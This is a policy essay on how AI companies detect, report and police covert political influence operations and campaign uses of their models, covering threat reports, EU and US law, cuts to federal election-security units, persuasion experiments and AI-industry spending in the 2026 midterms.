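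The companies have a good, though limited, defence. ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded on all three occasions, several of them in detail. OpenAI also published threat reports about text, which it had not committed to do under the accord. Congress had passed no law on AI in politics. In the European Union, ChatGPT's search function was subject to the general rules for search engines in 2024, but not to the stricter duties on election risks. The voluntary disclosures therefore went well beyond what the law required about influence operations, and the Brennan Center credited the more substantive ones with providing some accountability where governments had not. There is also a danger in criticising only the companies that disclose enough for outsiders to assess them.

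Disclosure alone did not let outsiders check the companies' claims. In May 2024, Dave Leichtman of Microsoft told CyberScoop in *AI companies promise to protect our elections* that people could look back after the election and see whether the companies had done a good job. When the Brennan Center looked back, it often couldn't tell, because the companies had never agreed on what to count and no outside group had a right to examine their records. It recommended that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, with academics and civil society experts supervising the auditors.

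### What a reader of a threat report can check

Threat reports contain more evidence than most of the answers to Warner, but outsiders can verify more of it for some types of claim than for others.

| Claim | Can an outsider check it? | Example from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A website belongs to an operation | Often, from the site and its source code | FakeReporter found STOIC's internet domain in the code of five sites |
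| Hardly anyone responded to the posts | Yes, while the posts are online or if someone has saved them | X suspended accounts that STORM-2035 was using |
| People in a particular country ran it | Partly, if another company or a government has its own evidence | Meta tied an Instagram account used by STORM-2035 to an older Iranian network |
| A particular company's model wrote the text | Rarely, unless the operators make a mistake | CopyCop published its instructions to the model in more than 90 articles |
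| The users asked the model for certain things | No | A2Z's requests for biographies and replies |
| The company banned a given number of accounts | No | OpenAI's clusters of ChatGPT accounts |
| The bans hit only the right people | No | Threat reports leave out suspicions that proved wrong |

The Stop News case is a good reason to publish web domains, because outsiders used public pages to correct OpenAI's rating of the operation. But when a platform suspends an account, its posts disappear from public view, along with evidence outsiders need, such as how many people replied. OpenAI had the same problem after Meta removed the Stop News accounts. Researchers who work from a published threat report usually start looking even later.

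Confirmation from another company helps because that company holds different records, so the two are less likely to make the same mistake. They still could, because the companies exchange leads and indicators. A reader of two matching reports can't tell how much each company worked out for itself and how much it accepted from the other.

Readers also can't learn much from the absence of a case. OpenAI did not explain how it chose the cases it described in 2024. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) notes that a recent Google bulletin on influence operations mentioned no campaign that used Google's own generative AI. Google might have found no such campaigns, left them out of that bulletin, or not looked very hard. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) seems right to describe reports from technology companies and independent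 monitors as offering "a glimpse" of how foreign adversaries are changing their tactics.

Wrongful bans are the hardest errors to detect from outside. If OpenAI mistakes a customer for a propagandist and bans the account, the case appears in no report unless the company publicly reports the customer as one. A count of bans that a company later reversed would give some idea of how often this happens, although it would miss people who never appealed.

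Outsiders can test how a product responds to requests, as several groups did in 2024, but the companies' terms made this harder. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited researchers from deliberately bypassing its safeguards "unless supported by OpenAI". The company had a network of outside testers, who had to apply to join and work under its rules. More than 350 people signed an open letter from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asking AI companies to protect independent testers, much as many software companies already protect people who look for security flaws. Such protection would make it easier to test refusals but would not help anyone check a takedown.

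### What social media companies released

Social media companies once released more of this evidence. For several years Twitter published archives of posts from the state-linked operations it removed. Researchers could read the posts, count the reactions and judge whether Twitter's description was fair. The engagement figure for the Royal Thai Army's network comes from this kind of research. Outsiders still had to trust Twitter's judgment about who was behind each operation, because the archives did not include the technical evidence for it.

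OpenAI's 2024 reports offered selected examples and web domains rather than a full release. OpenAI had better reasons than Twitter to withhold material because prompts, unlike tweets, are private. An operator's prompts may also contain the names of its targets, such as the critics whose posts Spamouflage studied, and a full release could expose those people to further harassment.

OpenAI could avoid most of that problem by publishing a dataset of only the model-written text its investigators find online, which is already public. The dataset would include dates and the number of reactions each post had when staff found it. Outsiders could then test a rating on the Breakout Scale without reading anyone's prompts, but they would still have to trust OpenAI that its model had written the text and that the dataset included the successful posts.

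Social media companies now give researchers less access to their data. *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve*, a February 2025 Just Security article, notes that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, and that X charges more for its data than most researchers can afford. This weakens checks on AI companies too, since Clemson University's researchers relied on posts from X to find both the Rwandan network and the reply network.

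Just Security also compares the accord with the Santa Clara Principles, which are transparency standards for social media companies. Under the principles, companies should report enforcement figures and the error rates of automated decisions. The accord gave only general examples of transparency, such as publishing policies or "providing updates on provenance research", so a company could satisfy it without releasing any figures.

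### The law in Europe and the American states

The European Union has gone further than the United States in giving outsiders a legal right to examine these companies. Its Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which put it in that group. Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be included.

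OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to elections, among other things, pay for independent audits, and give researchers access to data. These duties did not apply during the 2024 elections and still do not apply as of early December 2026.

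It is unclear how much ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) will reveal about influence operations. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine because its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, but propagandists mostly ask it to write and translate. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess, though they acknowledge that the question remains open. Operations that use the API, as A2Z did, seem even less likely to be covered by a rule written for search engines.

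The law gives researchers two kinds of access. Anyone doing qualifying research, including people at non-profits, may collect publicly accessible data from the service, but this will be of limited use because conversations with ChatGPT are private. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study risks to society and judge whether the company's countermeasures are adequate. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that AlgorithmWatch is already using this second kind of access to study Google's AI summaries. A vetted researcher might one day ask OpenAI for the records behind a takedown or a sample of bans it reversed. OpenAI could object that such records have nothing to do with search, and the Commission would have to decide.

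American states have mostly passed laws about deepfakes. These laws usually require a label on deceptive AI-made media about elections, and R Street's *AI and Elections* found that in most states nobody had yet challenged such a requirement in court. Outright bans have fared worse in court. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it probably violated free speech, and struck the law down the following year.

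Labels could help a voter who sees a fake recording of a candidate, but the public would learn very little from them about a network like A2Z. A labelling law also does not require a developer to disclose which accounts it has banned or why. R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, recommends relying on the public's scepticism instead of government protection from deception. Whatever the merits of deepfake laws, scepticism does little to help people check a company's claims about its private records.

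### The American units that closed or shrank

In 2024 several federal agencies could give a company a lead, or use their own intelligence to confirm who was behind an operation. Four days before the US election, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued a joint statement on Russian attempts to influence the vote. In 2025 the Trump administration closed or cut the units that did most of this work.

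| Unit | Work before the cuts | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated foreign operations and shared information with officials and social media companies | Disbanded in February 2025 |
| CISA's election and disinformation staff | Advised election officials and warned the public about foreign campaigns | Much reduced; the agency has lost about a third of its workforce |
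| State Department office on foreign information manipulation | Coordinated responses to Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda | Closed |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Led the coordination of intelligence on foreign influence | Scaled back, with many duties moved to other offices |

Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force on 5 February 2025, her first day in office. According to NPR (2025), the reasons she gave in her order were to free resources for more pressing matters and to "end risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion". CISA put staff who worked on foreign disinformation on leave, along with a team of ten regional election security advisers. Issue One's *America Exposed* (2025) lists the closure of the State Department office among that year's policy reversals.

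The Foreign Malign Influence Center, part of the national intelligence director's office, lasted until August. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Dismantling the Intelligence Community's Foreign Malign Influence Center* called it the last federal body dedicated to tracking state-sponsored interference. Congress had barred its formal closure until 2028, so Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, reduced it and moved its functions elsewhere. Gabbard had spoken of ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. Just Security replied that the centre had never recommended censoring particular sources or told people what to believe.

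Some federal work has continued or resumed. In May 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence assigned two officials to coordinate intelligence on election threats, although its annual threat assessment had omitted foreign threats to US elections for the first time in nearly a decade (Nextgov/FCW, *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats*, 2026). In September, Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's cyber and intelligence agencies to prioritise election defence (DiMolfetta, *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense*, 2026).

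Military agencies can look for foreign operations, but they are a poor substitute for offices that dealt with companies and local officials every week. DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) reports that by October 2026 sources were describing weaker cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners. For the 2024 vote, CISA set up a war room to exchange information with state and local officials and updated reporters every few hours. Just before the 2026 midterms, The New York Times expected the agency to be "largely absent", in a story quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

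When these units closed, outsiders lost a second opinion on who was behind an operation. The US Treasury, for example, disclosed information about the Moscow centre's server that no AI developer could have learned from its own logs. With fewer officials collecting and publishing such evidence, readers will more often have only a company's judgement to rely on. The closures did not end any formal supervision, because the units had never audited an AI company, inspected OpenAI's bans or reviewed its ratings.

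In *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026), the Brennan Center took some comfort that AI and social media companies could still find foreign operations themselves, "should they choose". It urged them to publish regular reports on the scale of the campaigns and how they had responded. The Brennan Center had found the year before that it couldn't verify many of the companies' claims, but by the summer of 2026 it had few other sources to rely on.

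### Has anything replaced the accord?

The accord's commitments ended at the end of 2024, and the companies do not seem to have agreed on a successor. The last related event the Munich Security Conference records is a February 2025 round table on the accord and the future of AI and elections.

Politicians and campaign groups have asked for new promises. In March 2026 Warner (2026) invited companies including Adobe, Anthropic, Bluesky and Canva to commit publicly to a list of measures before the midterms. He wanted social media platforms to keep a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules, which would restore some of what Twitter's archives had provided. But his list, like the accord, was mainly about fake images, audio and video, and Anthropic received the same recommendations as Adobe even though Anthropic's models produce none of these.

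In June, 24 civil rights and voting groups asked companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord and to publish how they carried it out. Their letter, *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), also requested transparency reports before and after the November elections. The groups wanted enforcement figures broken down by the rule a user broke, the language of the material, and whether a person or an automated system spotted it. That breakdown would have made Anthropic's 2024 total much more informative.

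Companies have instead issued separate plans. OpenAI's May 2026 plan covers voting information, cybersecurity, watermarks, enforcement and political bias, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms*. Bernard found similar statements from Anthropic and Google in June. Meta's election plan did not discuss safeguards for its own AI models, Microsoft did not seem to have updated its commitments from the previous cycle, and xAI had no clear election policy. In October, senior Democrats were still pressing AI developers and social media companies for stronger safeguards, according to DiMolfetta's *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* (2026).

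About two dozen technology executives signed a new voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September 2026. Beckedahl (2026), in *KI-Weltuntergang wird durch moralisch-bindende Selbstregulierung verhindert*, describes a text of roughly 300 words on "super intelligence", President Trump's term for advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent committee on their own boards and an outside auditor, which the Munich accord lacked. They will set the standards for these among themselves. Trump acknowledged that the agreement is not legally binding, and Beckedahl's account of its terms does not mention elections or influence operations.

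After the Democrats' large gains in the November midterms, the law firm WilmerHale told AI companies in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to expect more congressional oversight and to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. A committee can demand internal documents, which Warner could not do in his letters. The firm also warned companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to make sure that any commitments match what they tell regulators. Companies that follow this advice may keep their promises more carefully or make fewer of them.

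## By what right do private companies decide which political uses to stop?

In 2024 the same few companies wrote the rules on political use, investigated the customers who broke them and chose the penalties, though no legislature had asked them to. Their authority comes from owning the models and from the terms customers accept. That is enough to justify refusing to write text for fake personas, but it is a much weaker basis for stopping people from campaigning openly, or for publicising a case in which the company has a financial interest.

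### The case for private enforcement

Anyone who opens a ChatGPT account agrees to OpenAI's usage policies. That consent is weak, because nobody negotiates the terms and few people read them, but customers can go elsewhere. Kennedy's chatbot, for example, came back on another company's model. Banned users can also still speak in other ways.

A company may also decline to take part in a fraud. A printer doesn't need a court's permission to refuse to print a letter on forged school stationery. An AI developer would be more closely involved than the printer, because its model would also write the letter.

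In the United States, private companies can forbid things that the government can't, because the First Amendment restricts only the state. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A federal law against posting political opinions under an invented name would probably conflict with that precedent, at least where the author was American, but OpenAI can forbid its users to do this. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court wrote that a social media company's choices about which posts to show are generally protected expression. It has not decided whether the same protection applies when an AI company refuses a prompt or closes an account.

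Americans deny the state this power because they don't trust officials to decide whose politics are acceptable. The same worry still applies when a company with hundreds of millions of users makes the decision.

The best argument for letting AI developers decide is that they can sometimes see a deception that nobody else can. Once their staff know about it, continuing to provide the service would mean knowingly helping the operation. But this argument doesn't justify everything the companies did in 2024. It supports acting against concealed identity, which shows up in the logs, but gives no reason to stop a signed leaflet, which anyone can read and judge.

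### Notice, reasons and appeal

OpenAI's terms of use let the company suspend an account that breaks its rules or could cause harm. A user who thinks the suspension was a mistake can appeal to the support team. Anthropic can suspend an account without notice and takes appeals through an online form. Each company decides appeals against its own suspensions, and neither promises to show the user the evidence. An American customer could take OpenAI to arbitration, but the terms give the company so much discretion that the customer would have little to argue.

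Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a service that hosts users' content, such as a social network, must give reasons when it suspends an account for breaking its terms. All but the smallest online platforms must also run a free complaints procedure and deal with outside dispute bodies. ChatGPT users may not have these rights, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

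A fair objection is that explaining a ban helps guilty users avoid detection next time. An operator who learns that he was caught because he worked Beijing office hours will change his hours. A ban also often does little harm, since a banned ChatGPT user keeps his followers and published posts. These are good reasons to withhold the detailed evidence, but a company could still tell every banned user which rule it was enforcing and have someone who wasn't involved in the ban review the appeal.

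Companies sometimes lose a lot when an AI developer acts against them. OpenAI responded to the Phillips chatbot by suspending the account of the start-up that had built it. Being named in an OpenAI threat report may harm a firm more than losing its account. The evidence against STOIC, which OpenAI named, has held up well, but a marketing agency named by mistake could only complain afterwards or sue.

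### Reading users' conversations

AI investigators read drafts, including ones that nobody ever publishes, while social media investigators mostly read posts written for an audience. For its June 2026 report on Chinese operations, OpenAI used prompts, requests for code, and work reports that users had uploaded or asked ChatGPT to polish. One of these work reports analysed Facebook's recommendations, advertising tools and reporting system, and discussed how to keep backup accounts without the platform noticing the coordination. Investigators outside the company probably could not have obtained evidence this good.

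Nobody knows which accounts belong to propagandists until a person or a program has checked them. OpenAI's automated searches therefore cover many people who have done nothing wrong, even if staff read only a few of their conversations. A dissident drafting a leaflet or an employee writing about a strike might reasonably stop using a service that searches accounts this way.

In its 2026 election plan, OpenAI wrote that it enforces its policies "with privacy safeguards in place and clear review processes", but it did not describe either. To judge these, users would need to know what has to happen before an employee opens a conversation, who approves it, how long the company keeps the material and how often suspected users turn out to be innocent. Publishing this information would give people running influence operations very little help.

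Sharing information with governments raises a separate problem, because a company that passed on users' prompts could be giving officials political writing that they might otherwise have needed a warrant to see. Sharing a list of fake news sites' web addresses reveals almost nothing about real users.

### Rules against honest campaigning

A ban on using AI to write campaign material most hurts the candidates with the least money. A presidential campaign employs writers, data staff and lawyers, and can pay an engineer to run an open-weight model. A school board candidate may have only a laptop and a relative's help. Fifty free versions of a leaflet would help that candidate, but OpenAI's current rules still prohibit them. The rules allow internal briefings, which are more useful to a campaign with staff to brief.

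OpenAI originally imposed the ban because it did not know how persuasive its models might be. Researchers have since tested this in large experiments and found effects big enough to take seriously, but the results support a narrower ban than the one OpenAI wrote.

Around the 2024 American election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The pro-Harris model moved Trump supporters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved Harris supporters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. Researchers usually find smaller effects for video advertisements. Roughly a third of the change remained more than a month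 later.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes such conversations persuasive. They had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be persuasive. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

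Some of these results fit OpenAI's rule badly. The company had worried most about messages tailored to the individual, but giving a model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.43 points. The experiments did not test another use of personal data, choosing which voters to approach. Conversation made a bigger difference than personal information, as GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, a gap of 2.9 points. This implies that a message of that length, which a capable volunteer could also write, moved readers by about 7 points on its own.

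A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, the models beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6, although the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. In the second, after another eight hours of coaching with the model that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. The gap closed only when the researchers made the model write as briefly and as slowly as a person. Without those limits, the model had averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

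Conversations with AI models can change behaviour as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that talking to a model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. How far a model changed opinions did not predict how many signatures it produced, so opinion surveys may be a poor guide to how a campaign chatbot would affect behaviour.

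All these people had agreed to take part in a study, and those in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. A real campaign first has to get people to reply. Suppose a conversation moves a voter 10 points and 40 per cent of that shift remains after a month. If one voter in a hundred agrees to talk, the average shift after a month among everyone the campaign contacted is 0.04 points.

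The evidence therefore gives some support to a ban on chatbots that argue with voters on a campaign's behalf, particularly if people become more willing to talk to them, but little to a ban on emails and leaflets. Labeling the chatbots wouldn't remove the concern, because people who knew they were talking to a machine still changed their minds. A rule on accuracy might do more good. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, warned that the errors are uneven and occur even when a model is told to be truthful.

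A determined campaign could also evade the ban. In the 2025 experiments, a second model picked the most convincing of at least a dozen possible replies from a small open-weight Llama model. This raised the Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The second model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so a campaign would need a substitute, but a well-funded campaign could probably build one. Anthropic's rules since September 2025, which allow the school-board candidate's leaflet, are closer to what the experiments support.

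### Whose operations get caught

OpenAI applies the same definition of a covert influence operation to everyone, but its methods work better against some operators than others. The company blocks access from China, so a user there breaks its rules just by logging in, while an American operator does not. OpenAI may also give some operations higher priority. In June 2026 it described its mission as including work against "authoritarian regimes and their proxies". It attributed none of the operations in its 2024 reports to the US government or an American party.

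Some difference in how companies treat foreign and domestic operators is defensible. American law bars foreigners from spending money on US elections, while the courts protect a citizen's right to express opinions anonymously. A foreign ministry that poses as a crowd of voters has no comparable claim to take part. OpenAI also acted against operators in friendly countries, such as STOIC in Israel, and against A2Z, which it traced to the United States. But if enforcement mostly catches foreigners, readers of threat reports will get a distorted idea of where manipulation comes from.

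Small countries tend to get less protection. ElevenLabs protected EU politicians' voices less well than American ones, and OpenAI did not publicly describe the Ghanaian network until about two months after the vote. A company with few investigators has to prioritize, and a US presidential election affects more people than one in Ghana. That is a reasonable way to allocate staff, but Ghanaians have no say in it and little influence over a company in San Francisco.

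### Pressure from governments

Private enforcement would lose much of its justification if government officials chose the targets, because the government would then be using a company to do what the First Amendment forbids it to do itself. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users accused the federal government of this in *Murthy v. Missouri*, arguing that the White House, the FBI, CISA and federal health officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections.

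In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the plaintiffs, without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that none of the plaintiffs had standing, the personal stake needed to sue. They had not shown that a particular official had caused a particular platform to restrict their posts and would probably do so again. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and had begun doing so before much of their contact with the officials. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, thought at least one plaintiff had standing.

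The Court therefore didn't settle in *Murthy* where persuasion ends and coercion begins. A month earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the justices had unanimously reaffirmed that officials may not coerce a private party into suppressing speech for them. So the FBI can tell OpenAI about a suspicious website, but it can't threaten to investigate the company to make it close somebody's account. Much of the real contact between officials and companies falls between those examples, and a banned user may never learn about it.

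Republicans in Congress then applied the same suspicion to AI. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the chair of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet and Microsoft. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration, to learn whether officials had pushed them to censor lawful speech in AI products. The question was legitimate, since several of the companies had made voluntary commitments on AI at the White House in 2023. But the letters also put pressure on the companies, because a company that expects a committee to treat a takedown as censorship has a reason to carry out fewer. Jordan did not write to xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, was then working for President Trump.

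By the summer of 2026 some officials wanted more foreign interference exposed, at least on one subject.

### A report about the company's own critics

That subject was data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI companies depend. Brumfiel (2026), in *The theory taking the rich by storm*, cites a Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed building them in their communities. A Harvard/MIT survey reported in Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) found less opposition, with 40 per cent in favour and 32 per cent against.

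Several investors and officials blamed foreigners. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum spoke of "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a vast project in Utah, accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government. Brumfiel checked one organisation's tax records and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. O'Leary later said he had "no evidence" for the accusation, according to *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026). In early June the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and two White House advisers for a briefing on Chinese influence.

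OpenAI published its own findings on 10 June. It had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The first, which it named Data Center Bandwagon, had asked for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction, in which power suppliers commit to being available in future. Accounts posing as Americans posted the comics on X with links to genuine news stories. The false identities and the users' own work reports are good evidence of a covert operation under the definition OpenAI had used since 2024. It does not matter under that definition that the message was largely accurate. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) noted that the accounts "used facts that happen to be true".

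The second group, Tech and Tariffs, produced cartoons attacking American trade policy, instructing the model to show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. OpenAI also linked the group to X accounts that falsely claimed somebody had stolen their ChatGPT data. The evidence for this link was thinner, because none of those accounts seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models. The company relied instead on how they interacted with the other accounts. It could not establish which institution the users worked for.

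OpenAI gave a Category One rating on the Breakout Scale, listed under the tariff campaign, and found little or no engagement with most of the posts. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), the web version of the other case, contains no rating. CyberScoop reported ratings of one and two for the two campaigns. OpenAI called the argument over AI "a legitimate debate" and wrote that such operations latch onto "sincerely held beliefs". Nimmo told reporters that the Chinese operators had not created the debate and that he saw no sign they had influenced it.

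In the same document, though, OpenAI called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership" and argued that an operation against a company in such an important industry "should raise concerns". It did not mention that it was building data centres itself. By August its chief executive, Sam Altman, was acknowledging that "clearly, people hate data centers" while the company expanded its data centre programme, Stargate (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’*).

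Critics mostly accepted that the accounts were fake but objected to how others would use the finding. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive* called it a "convenient narrative" for developers facing local opposition. On the day OpenAI published, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate, according to WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*. Graphika, which had been tracking the subject for a year, told WIRED that Americans were leading the online opposition. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reviewed the main reports on foreign influence and judged the known operations tiny compared with the local backlash. Richards argued more broadly that dissent becomes easier to dismiss once somebody ties it to a foreign power.

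Others welcomed the report. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) accepted the findings and called data centres a ripe topic for interference. FDD is a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Beijing. John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, said Americans had "legitimate questions about data centres" but that the Chinese Communist Party was exploiting them, according to The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America’s tech debates*.

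OpenAI was right to report the operation even though it was one of the targets. If it had stayed silent, the accounts' deception would have gone unexposed, and a later leak would have looked worse. But outsiders can't tell whether it would have devoted a report to two networks with almost no audience if they had praised data centres. OpenAI could have reduced that doubt by declaring its interest on the first page and asking Graphika or a university team to examine the posts before publication. A few comic strips on X that hardly anyone saw can't account for American voters rejecting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November.

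### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their leaders were also paying to influence the election directly, largely through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

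The largest network, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation and a national AI law that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. The rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related non-profit in February. Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Meta funded its own committees for state races in Texas and Illinois, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

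The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York State's AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. In the Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Both networks were more cautious after that. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Altman had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

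Political spending can create a conflict of interest even when it is ineffective. Suppose Bores's staff had drafted his speeches in ChatGPT, which OpenAI's rules allow. OpenAI would have held the private drafts of a candidate whom its president, Greg Brockman, was paying to defeat, and its staff would have decided whether posts by the candidate's supporters broke the rule on campaign messaging. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI misused such a position, and Brockman made his donations personally. Anthropic would have been in the same position with a candidate whom Public First opposed. Both companies could keep executives who give to campaigns out of decisions about political accounts without hindering their investigations much.

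### Who else could decide?

Legislators have the mandate that companies lack. OpenAI supports two bills in Congress. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would prohibit knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates, and the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act would lead to voluntary guidelines for election offices. Neither would do much about a network like A2Z, which posted opinions under invented names. A law broad enough to cover those opinions would conflict with *McIntyre*. Congress might have more success requiring companies to give notice, hear appeals and declare conflicts of interest, without telling them which political uses to allow.

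An independent body could decide some appeals. Meta set up its Oversight Board in 2020, funds it through a trust and accepts its rulings on individual posts. A similar panel for AI developers would have to read private prompts, which would add to the privacy problem, and it couldn't review every ban. It would be better suited to a few kinds of sensitive cases, such as a firm that disputes being named in a threat report, a domestic political group that loses its account, or an operation targeting the developer's own business.

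Shared industry standards would be quicker to arrange, but the Munich accord was easy to sign partly because it required so little of its signatories. A stricter agreement could do harm if it went beyond procedure. At present, a customer whom OpenAI bans by mistake can go to another supplier, and this is a large part of why private bans are tolerable. If every developer enforced the same blacklist, no other developer would serve that customer. Common rules on notice, appeals and published figures would not create this risk.

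Finally, AI companies could leave the job to social media platforms and the state. Nobody would then need to read users' drafts, and platforms have more practice at judging posts. But platforms would detect each operation later than AI companies could, and they have no control over articles on an operator's own website. A government can compel evidence and impose sanctions, as the US Treasury did with the Moscow centre, though the US government has since closed or cut many of the offices that did this work. Governments also run such operations or benefit from them. Rwanda's ruling party was unlikely to investigate a network that praised it, and a ban by a foreign company was one of the few checks available to Rwandans.
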